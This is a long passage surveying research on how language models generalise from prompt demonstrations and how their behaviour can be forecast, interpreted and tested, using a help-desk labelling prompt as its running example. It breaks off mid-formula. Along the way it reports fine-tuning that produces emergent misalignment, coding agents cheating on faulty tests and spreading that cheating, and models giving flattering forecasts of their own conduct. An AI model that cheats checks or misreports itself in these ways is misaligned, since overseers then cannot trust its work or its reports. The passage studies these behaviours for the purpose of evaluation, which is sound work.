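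A base model can infer who wrote a text. For *The many masks LLMs wear*, a writer at Understanding AI gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B 143 words of a colleague's recent article. The model named the colleague as the author, although the article was published after the model's release. But it imitated his writing poorly when it continued the article, so a model can recognise an author without being able to write like them.

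The Bayesian arithmetic that applies to demonstrations can also explain how several facts together identify a person even if none does so alone. Suppose a model gives odds of one to a million that the speaker is a certain historical figure, and each new fact is ten times as likely to be true of that figure as of other people. If the facts are independent, six of them bring the odds to about even, and nine bring them to 1,000 to 1.

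Wen and colleagues tested this with six figures: Adolf Hitler, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Grigori Rasputin, L. Ron Hubbard, Ayn Rand and Bernie Madoff. For each, the prompt held 90 to 102 harmless biographical facts, written as questions and answers. The answers for Hitler included the alias "Wolf" and the name of his dog, Blondi. The researchers then asked for the speaker's name and for facts missing from the prompt, such as the name of Hitler's doctor. To supply a missing fact, the model has to identify the speaker and then recall something about that person.

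From 2 trillion training tokens onward, OLMo3-32B named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers used only five test questions for each historical figure and sampled 200 answers to each question. Repeated sampling reduces random variation in the answers but does not broaden the set of questions, so one question can move the score by 20 points. A swing of 75 points still means that the answers to several questions changed.

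An overseer who asked the model only for its name would have found it stable. "Who are you?" is therefore a weak test of the person that a prompt implies. It is better to ask questions that this person would answer differently from the usual assistant. The test also shows a weakness in filters that check one line at a time, because no single fact in the prompt was objectionable. However, it measured knowledge about Hitler, not whether the model adopted his opinions. Bigelow and colleagues' curves for personal attitudes come closer to measuring that, but their demonstrations expressed the attitudes directly.

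The six help desk replies suggest a more ordinary author, an employee with authority over refunds. One way to check whether the model has picked up this trait is to give it tickets that ask for a discount or an exception to the rules and count how often it grants one.

### Broad shifts after fine-tuning

The most worrying possibility is that narrow examples change a model's behavior on unrelated questions. The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to general questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The alarming interpretation is that a small amount of bad data can turn the assistant into a malicious character, and that tests on code alone would miss the change.

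Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 real user questions that a model could answer harmfully and used the original model's activations to measure how close each question was to the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. There was almost no such correlation before fine-tuning.

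The data's format also mattered. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They found no single internal direction for misalignment that worked across datasets. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction taken from that model lowered the rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

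The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method predicts. It comes from the layer of the network that gave the best result, and it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which hide much of the variation between single questions. GPT-5.4's scores also had a correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. The general pattern appeared in many layers, so it is unlikely to be a product of choosing the best one, but a forecast for a single question would be much less certain. Being able to predict that a model will give dangerous advice near its training data also doesn't make that advice harmless.

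Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a second regularity in fine-tuned models. If p is the rate of unsafe answers in the area of the training data and q the rate in another area, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, and α and β depend on the two areas. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a rate of 50% in the first area predicts 31% in the second, and a rate of 84% predicts 54%. The line fitted closely for all 14 pairs of areas in their main comparison, covering unsafe advice and flattery. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were good for flattery, explaining a median of 94% of the variation, but less so for unsafe advice, at 67%.

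Wen and colleagues found that the same training on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. After further training on good answers, the models in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) passed the standard tests but still misbehaved occasionally when a prompt resembled the insecure code. Researchers also disagree about the cause of the misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, in addition to making the assistant more malicious.

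### Broad shifts from a prompt

None of those results shows what examples in a prompt will do, and one direct comparison of fine-tuning and prompting found a sharp difference. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on those numbers, another copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the researchers instead put the same kind of data in the prompt of GPT-4.1 nano, its preferences never moved towards the target animal. A help desk therefore has little reason to worry about hidden signals of this kind in its six replies, but it would have more reason if it later fine-tuned a model on thousands of drafts.

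Openly malicious examples make a model's answers to other questions more harmful. Li and colleagues gave four models eight demonstrations of malicious answers to general questions, then asked them a random set of user questions. The answers averaged 17 on a 100-point harmfulness scale, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 50 when the models were instructed to be evil. The demonstrations were broad, so the result doesn't show that narrow ones have the same effect.

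In this comparison, harmfulness fell with distance only in the fine-tuned models, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply produce an evil persona. But they apparently measured distance from the insecure code for the prompted models too. Those models had never seen that code, so there was little reason to expect their answers to depend on distance from it. A fairer test would measure the prompted models' distance from the eight demonstrations.

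Li and colleagues also cite *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (Afonin and colleagues, 2026), which reported that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment too. That risk therefore can't be ruled out for prompts, even though hidden signals did not transfer.

Such a shift can fade when a new agent takes over. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of coding agents problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. On the first problem, some agents saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while others saw an empty record. On a second problem, in the same conversation but with an empty record for everyone, 70% of the first group cheated, compared with 32% of the second. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates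 were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Behavior also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so this is evidence about prompts. But the second problem was another programming task with a faulty test, so it tested transfer to similar work, not to unrelated questions.

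For the help desk, the risk is greatest when one long prompt is used for several jobs. If the software keeps approved replies in the prompt and an employee then uses the same conversation to write a refund policy, the replies may affect the policy. Starting a new conversation for each job removes those replies and most of the risk.

If the company can't separate the jobs, it can test questions unrelated to tickets with and without the six replies. Some should use the same layout as the examples, because a shift may appear only there. Cheng and colleagues' theorem gives a number of drafts to read. To see each of N kinds of behaviour at least once with probability 1 − δ, when each occurs in at least a share p of drafts, it is enough to read

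m = log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

independent drafts, or N if that is larger. With ten kinds of bad conduct, p = 5% and δ = 5%, m is 104. If none of the ten appears in 104 drafts, the employee has good evidence that each occurs in less than 5% of them. A help desk that sends 1,000 replies a day could still send nearly 50 bad ones of each kind, and lowering p to 0.1% raises the number of drafts to about 5,300.

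## Reading the model's internal activity for signs of the rule in use

The tests so far all judge a model by what it writes. If the six original tickets have led it to sort by anger, nobody will notice until a customer happens to send a diagnostic query. The company could correct the prompt before then if the model's activations showed which rule it was using on ordinary tickets. The activations might also reveal a feature missing from the employee's list of candidate rules, which a set of diagnostic tickets can't do.

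Only someone with access to a model's activations can read its internal activity. Developers and anyone who runs a model with published weights have this access, but customers of a hosted model usually don't.

### Induction heads

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt, and each layer adds to it. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what followed it. Take the text "Marta Okafor called. Please ring Marta", and suppose that each name is one token:

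1. In an early layer, one head adds to the vector at "Okafor" the information that the previous token was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer searches for a position that follows an earlier "Marta", and finds "Okafor".
3. This head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as in the two-layer networks where they had first found them. Some of these heads can also choose between several earlier matches. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16 sentences in which only the preceding words showed which match was right, and found heads that attended to the right match.

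### Function vectors

Copying can't complete a list such as "hot -> cold, early -> late, empty ->", because "full" appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd and colleagues proposed another mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They found that a small set of heads carries a compact summary of the task, and extracted it in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that show opposites, and record each head's average output at the last token.
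2. Shuffle the answers in such prompts, so that the examples no longer show opposites.
3. Insert one head's average output into the shuffled prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.
4. Add up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. The sum is the function vector.

In an example from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), adding this vector to the model's activations on the bare prompt "good:" makes the model answer "bad". Hendel, Geva and Globerson described a similar "task vector" in 2023. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that they took it from the model's vector at a token instead of from selected heads.

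*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt removed (or "ablated") heads by replacing their outputs with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. Removing induction heads also lowered it somewhat, but mostly because some of those heads scored highly as function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept those heads, removing the other induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as removing random heads.

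Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more for that measure in all but the smallest models.

Induction heads and function-vector heads seem to be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. An overseer looking for signs of a rule should therefore start with the function-vector heads.

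### Whether demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how single demonstrations combine into a function vector. To isolate one demonstration, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that demonstration and the query, much as in the blocking experiments on made-up words. This gave a separate vector for each demonstration. They then tried to rebuild the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

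v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depended on a demonstration's position and were the same for a whole batch of prompts. The rebuilt vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean an identical direction), and explained at least 87.5% of the real vectors' variation. Inserting the rebuilt vectors into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the real vectors gave.

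The attention weights changed when information could pass between examples. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two in three examples were ambiguous, as "put -> put" would be if the task could be either to give the past tense or to repeat the word. In one set of prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the attention, close to an equal share, when the researchers blocked information from passing between examples, and 61% in the intact model. This may partly explain why a single example that identifies the task can have such a large effect.

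An engineer could use this to check whether the calm payment ticket in the revised prompt receives more attention than the other seven. That would show that the ticket influences the model, but not which rule the model infers from it. The experiments used simple word tasks, mostly with three to ten examples, and they show only that the summary is roughly additive. Later layers turn the summary into an answer and may not respond in proportion to it, so an overseer can't predict error rates by adding up the effects of single tickets.

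### When a second task becomes active

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to reading off the active rule in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted the outputs of attention heads into words, using the same table that turns a model's final vector into its next token. Some heads' outputs described the task. For instance, when prompts asked for a country's capital, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "cities", whether the prompt used an instruction or examples. On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads.

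One prompt pairs "Siri" with "Apple" and "Hwasong-6" with "North Korea", then gives "Bluesmobile" for the model to complete. The intended answer is the maker, Dodge. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 and its country, and the model answered "America". Compared with prompts without an ambiguous pair, this one had fewer and weaker heads for "maker" and stronger heads for "country".

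Yang and colleagues also took prompts that the model had got wrong and replaced the outputs of the intended task's heads with stronger outputs from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. Across 17 tasks, such interventions recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, so these heads are only part of the mechanism. The researchers described the ambiguity results as exploratory.

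The method would be harder to apply to tickets. "Cities" is informative because the word does not appear among the examples, whereas "payment" appears in half of the tickets. A head that gives "payment" might reflect only what the ticket is about. The engineer would have to compare the head's output here with its output on prompts where the model is known to use the payment rule, and on others where it is known to use the anger rule.

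### A circuit for labelling sentences

Gao and Gao traced a whole computation from demonstrations to answer, for prompts that sort sentences into two classes with arbitrary labels. They studied the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Here is a prompt of that kind with tickets:

```
My card was charged twice -> tavo
How do I mute the sounds -> mirel
The payment keeps failing -> tavo
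Where can I find the manual -> mirel
You took my money again ->
```

In Qwen3-4B, the steps would be roughly these:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each ticket to the label after it. The vector at "tavo" then holds both the label and the fact that it followed a payment problem.
2. Other heads detect that labels have repeated. Without this signal, the heads in step 4 attend mostly to the start of the prompt and retrieve no label.
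3. At the last arrow, two heads work out the class of the new ticket.
4. About ninety "reader" heads compare that class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the probability of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

To test the steps, Gao and Gao used patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. They made pairs of prompts that differed in a single sentence. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class lowered the log-odds of the right label by 2.87. A replacement from the same class changed the log-odds by only 0.08, so the drop came almost entirely from the change of class. Copying only the part of the label tokens' activations that readers use for matching, in the layers that contain most readers, reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 drop.

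In another test on Qwen, twenty readers accounted for about 60% of the change between two such prompts. Readers accounted for about half of the change in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3. Removing twenty readers from Qwen lowered the log-odds by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

In a stricter test, Gao and Gao kept only the circuit intact, replacing the output of every head outside it at the query with that head's output on a different prompt. With 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads intact, the model kept 50% to 60% of its log-odds, depending on the labels. With 189 heads intact, the log-odds were more than twice those of the full model. Gao and Gao take this as a sign that the circuit is complete in the layers that matter, because many of the heads left out lower the log-odds. But a prediction based on those 189 heads alone would be far too confident.

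They also tried to predict how a reader divides its attention. If n of the N labels in the prompt match the query's class, the share of attention on the matching labels should be

n × e^L / (n × e^L + (N − n) + c)

where L measures how strongly the head prefers a matching label, and c stands for the attention it gives to the rest of the prompt. With values of L and c fitted on prompts with 12 demonstrations, the formula also worked on prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 7 percentage points in Qwen and 4 in Llama. On prompts with 18 demonstrations it failed. The median errors were 15 and 13 points, and the formula predicted too much attention for more than nine heads in ten. Even a detailed account of the mechanism did not carry over to a prompt half as long again.

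The model could not use some classes, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, however many demonstrations the prompt held. In each case, a simple classifier could not find the class in the model's activations at the query. Gao and Gao therefore suggest checking those activations for a class before writing a few-shot prompt, which an overseer could do before any testing. The link is a correlation, but accuracy rose from 50% to 71% when they inserted the missing class information by hand.

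The main tests of the circuit used short sentences, two classes and at most 12 demonstrations. Most of the circuit survived post-training in the one model checked, where the base model's 189 heads still carried 79% of the demonstrations' influence when the labels were ordinary words.

### Forecasting an answer before its first token

A forecaster can also learn from many examples how activations relate to answers, without identifying the mechanism that connects them. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 prompts from real conversations four times each. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's activations while it read the prompt and its average activations while it wrote its answers. They then trained a second, smaller network to predict the answer activations from the prompt activations, which are available before the model writes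 anything.

The predictions explained 87% of the variation between new prompts from the same source. Without further training, they explained 73% and 68% on two other collections.

The researchers then tried to predict unwanted behaviour, using WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that provoke unexpected answers. They trained classifiers to recognise behaviours such as deception from the activations of real answers, then applied these classifiers to the forecasts. On 532 new prompts, this method identified unwanted answers better than a classifier that used the prompt's activations directly. It did better for all four groups of behaviour tested, though some of the gains were small. A developer could use the classifiers' scores to choose which prompts to sample many times, which would avoid much of the sampling otherwise needed to find rare behaviour. For this test, however, the forecaster had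 also trained on other WeirdChat prompts, and another language model, GPT-6 Luna, had supplied the labels, which people did not check extensively.

An R² of 0.87 is little help in predicting whether the model will label a calm payment ticket URGENT. Most of the variation between answers probably reflects their subject, language and length, and the difference between two one-word labels may be a tiny part of it. In the same paper, activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted Gemma 4's answer activations almost as well as Gemma 4's own did (82% of the variation against 85%). Qwen's activations can't show how Gemma has interpreted a particular prompt, so much of the forecast must be based on what the prompt is about.

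### What counts as evidence

The weakest evidence that a model uses a rule is that a classifier can find the rule in its activations. Jiao and colleagues point out that this can't show when the model uses the information. The classifier may also succeed by a shortcut. In a two-option task in *Before the Choice* (2026), a classifier correctly identified the option the model had not chosen 68.8% of the time, but a control that identified the chosen option and named the other was right 81.8% of the time. The ticket prompt has the same weakness, because a classifier trained only on tickets like the six demonstrations could not distinguish a payment rule from an anger rule.

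A strong signal from a "task head", meaning one that responds to the demonstrated rule, doesn't show that the model will follow the rule. Patching and ablation show whether a head affects the answer, and some task heads work against the right one. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that removing such heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task. In one case, heads that opposed the right answer on a numerical rule supported it when the task was to give opposites.

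Yet a component can help predict a behaviour without causing it. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training data fitted both the rule that a string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the rule that its brackets must be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but they differed in which rule they followed on strings like this one.

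Some networks had attention heads that tracked the nesting on ordinary strings, and these networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the diagnostic strings. When the researchers disrupted these heads' attention, networks with one type of head followed the rule less often, as expected, but networks with the more common type followed it more often. The more common heads had therefore been reducing use of the rule, even though their presence predicted it.

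The same experiment shows a limit of ablation. Disrupting the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on diagnostic strings. An engineer who switches off a head and sees no change on ordinary tickets has learned little about what that head does on unusual ones.

To support a forecast, an internal sign must predict behaviour in cases that were not used to find it. Li and colleagues showed this on networks they had held back, but they needed many networks whose behaviour they already knew. Those networks had also learned their rule in training, not from a prompt.

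### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows that reading a model's internal activity works better than a behavioural test on a new prompt and a new model. He and Jiralerspong compared their forecasts with other readings of the activations, but not with the simpler method of sampling a few answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

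A fair comparison would take several models and several ambiguous prompts that the researchers had not used before. One forecaster would see only the activations on ordinary tickets, and another would see the model's answers to 10, 20 or 40 diagnostic tickets. Both would then predict the model's answers to a further set of tickets. The first forecaster would also have to find the relevant heads, which differ between models. Most of Qwen3-4B's are in layers 21 to 29 of 36, and Llama-3.2-3B's are in layers 14 to 27 of 28. Finding them in a new model takes many runs on prompts with known rules, and finding out which rule a model follows usually requires diagnostic queries anyway.

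For the ticket prompt, the employee should rely on the 80 one-word answers, because they are easy to collect and measure the behaviour directly. A company that runs its own model could still use the activations to decide what to test. If heads that describe the task give words such as "complaint" or "refund", the employee can write tickets that vary those features separately and see whether the labels change.

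## Recording a forecast, scoring it and deciding how many cases to test

The employee has test results for the ticket prompt, but the company needs to know how the model will handle next month's tickets. Predicting that from the test results takes judgement, for example about whether the model will make more mistakes on long messages than on short ones. If the employee writes the forecast down, the company can check later how good that judgement was.

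### Writing down a forecast and scoring it

Before looking at any new answers, the employee divides the expected tickets into classes and writes down the probability that the model will label a ticket in each class correctly. A single probability for all tickets would hide differences between classes, since the model may be nearly perfect on short messages and poor on long ones. The employee also records the date, the exact prompt, the model version and the rule for deciding which label is correct.

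A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a forecast q it is

(q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way.

The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is p, the average cost of forecasting q is

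p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 0.7 but writes 0.9 to sound confident has an expected penalty of 0.25 per ticket, instead of the 0.21 they would have by writing 0.7.

Here is an invented result for 200 tickets. The baseline gives every ticket the model's overall accuracy from last month, 85%.

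| Kind of ticket | Forecast | Correct labels | Average score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with both features or neither | 0.95 | 97 of 100 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| Calm, about a payment | 0.85 | 45 of 50 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Long, with several complaints | 0.60 | 28 of 50 | 0.248 | 0.331 |
| All | | 170 of 200 | 0.100 | 0.128 |

The employee's forecasts had a 22% lower penalty than the baseline. Most of the gain comes from expecting trouble with long tickets, although those tickets have the worst score in the table. Their outcomes were split almost evenly, so no forecast that gives them all the same probability, such as 60%, can score well.

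Without a baseline, a good score may mean only that the events were easy to predict. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answers change after 5% of edits to its prompt. A forecaster who always says "no change" is right 95% of the time without knowing anything about any particular edit. The paper therefore reports how much a forecaster improves on a dummy predictor that uses only the overall frequencies.

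The 200 tickets test only three judgements, one for each class. A forecast about a whole batch, such as a 70% chance of at least 80 correct labels in 100, counts as one event, with a penalty of 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. The company needs a few dozen such forecasts to tell whether the employee's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time.

### How well people forecast

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. People didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs more likely to prompt a revision.

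They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict people's revisions, and used it to estimate what people would believe about eight models. A model scored higher when people were confident in answers that turned out right and doubtful about answers that turned out wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, so people's expectations fitted it best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that people become overconfident about the most capable models where mistakes are serious.

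The gap behind that conclusion is small. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score mostly measures how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong. The two figures correspond to average confidence of about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, and both are based on BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions. Overconfidence about wrong answers was nearly as large for the weak models as for the strong ones. All eight models are old, and the participants generalised from one answer to another question rather than from demonstrations to a query.

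People also seem to assume that what is hard for them is hard for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school maths problems. It solved 82% of them, and its success was not correlated with how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though about half as strongly as they did for a person. Its failures on problems that people find easy also lowered their expectations more than its failures on hard ones.

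In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was better on one set of problems and worse on the other. At the end, 34% of those shown the AI as a named chatbot chose it for both sets, compared with 15% of those shown it as a "black box". An employee who sees the model mislabel one very simple ticket may similarly lower the forecast for every class, though the failure is evidence mainly about tickets like that one.

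Reading a model's explanations may raise forecasters' confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. When people saw GPT-4's explanation of an earlier answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each condition, chance could easily produce a two-point gain in accuracy.

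Studies in which people forecast directly from a set of demonstrations are hard to find. In the nearest test, *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (2024) used a small language model, RoBERTa-large, to predict how well other models would do on a task from the task's instruction. Adding two demonstrations to those models' prompts raised their scores by roughly 2 to 6 points but did not make the scores easier to predict. So we don't know how well an experienced employee can forecast from eight labelled tickets, and the company's own record of scored forecasts may be the best evidence it can get.

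### Asking a model for the forecast

Camassa and Shiller's models were only somewhat better than a constant guess at predicting whether they would follow an instruction or a pattern of examples. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-prediction more broadly, on nine models and nine kinds of behaviour. One was how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, measured separately for each exam subject. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates:

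| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The forecasters in the third and fourth rows also saw the exact test questions. Asking a model about itself gave no better forecast than asking it about AI agents in general, so its answers seem to reflect general knowledge of how assistants behave. Models also gave flattering forecasts of themselves, putting their own rate 0.15 lower than a generic agent's where a high rate was harmful.

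The last row suggests that a simple baseline for the help desk is to run the new tickets through two or three other models and predict that the company's model will do poorly where they do. This won't work for every behaviour. The correlation was 0.89 for cheating on tests but −0.09 for one set of tasks about keeping to a policy, where models differ more. The employee also needs some measurements from the company's model to set the overall level.

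Even strong models get simple facts about themselves wrong. Zeng and colleagues inserted a short misleading statement into a maths problem, and GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. When asked whether the statement would change its answer, GPT-5.5 said no, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model remained overconfident even after its own successes and failures were included in its prompt, although some Claude models became much less overconfident.

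A model's explanations don't reliably help others predict its behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five models a transcript and had them predict how another model would respond to altered versions of the input. Adding that model's own explanation didn't improve their predictions. After training meant to improve the explanations, they helped the weaker forecasters but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

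Zeng and colleagues trained three families of open models to predict their own behaviour better, but found no consistent sign that the models had gained special access to their own workings. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its behaviour also changes that behaviour, so the model partly describes how it behaved before the training. Researchers have also trained models to predict how fine-tuning on a given dataset would change their answers. Their predictions beat simple baselines on bad advice and everyday preferences, but a person could have guessed many of those results, and the researchers had no truly surprising cases to test.

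### Forecasters trained on another model's behaviour

A separate model can also learn to forecast from records of another model's past runs. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a forecaster for reasoning models. It reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from one run and predicts either how often the reasoning model would give the same answer again or how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. To produce training data, they ran the reasoning model ten times on each prompt and, for the second task, ten more times on each shortened version.

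For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's predictions of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs but lacked the forecaster's training, reached 0.22 and 0.27. When predicting the effect of removing parts of the prompt, the forecaster reached 0.65, GPT-5.4 0.42 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.52. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the other two models' computing power.

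The second task resembles the help desk's question of which of the eight demonstrations a label depends on. But the researchers removed parts of maths problems and factual claims, not demonstrations, and their forecasters needed training on each new kind of material. When a forecaster for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, was moved to an unfamiliar set of logic puzzles, its correlation for repeated answers was 0.005. This rose to 0.44 after up to about 600 steps of further training. Levy and colleagues say they have not established how well the method carries over to very different tasks. The need for fresh data also limits the judges that predict success on a single query.

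General-purpose models can forecast some things without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, with an R² of 0.49. The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69%, with an R² of 0.13. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with Opus 5.5 having an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another.

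Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated the size of changes, but for someone using the forecasts, the predicted changes were too large. The paper fits a line from outcomes to predictions, and on such a line even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks too cautious unless it can foresee everything. For Opus 5.5, an actual gain of 2 standard deviations went with a predicted gain of about 1.2. Estimating the outcome from a prediction requires the line in the other direction, whose slope is R² divided by the reported slope. For Opus 5.5 that is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, so when it predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain was about 0.8 on average. For Kimi K3 the figure is about 0.6.

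The employee could ask a strong model which edits to the ticket prompt are likely to help, and test those first. The forecast shouldn't replace the test, since nobody has checked how well models make such forecasts for prompts like the company's.

Forecasting may get easier as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated a model's underlying belief about a case from some of its outputs and used the estimate to predict its other outputs. Weak models' choices followed the estimate only loosely. Stronger models came closer to switching their choice when the estimate crossed a fixed threshold, so an observer needed less information about each new setting to predict what they would do.

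### How many tickets to test

For common errors, the number of tickets depends on how precise the forecast has to be. Measuring an error rate near 15% to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 tickets. Rare but serious errors need a different calculation, because the test may not contain any. Suppose the company fears that a draft reply will promise an unapproved refund, and none of 300 drafts does.

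The formula used earlier to decide how many drafts to read also works in reverse. If n independent drafts contain no failure, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which such a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the bound is about 1%, so a model that passes all 300 cases could still fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 replies.

| Drafts tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 100,000 replies |
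|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many drafts. One failure in 300 drafts raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. The company should decide how many drafts to test before it starts, because someone who stops testing whenever the results look good will get a bound that is too low.

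The drafts must also be independent, and drafts for rewordings of one ticket are not. To allow for this, a common approximation divides the number of drafts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

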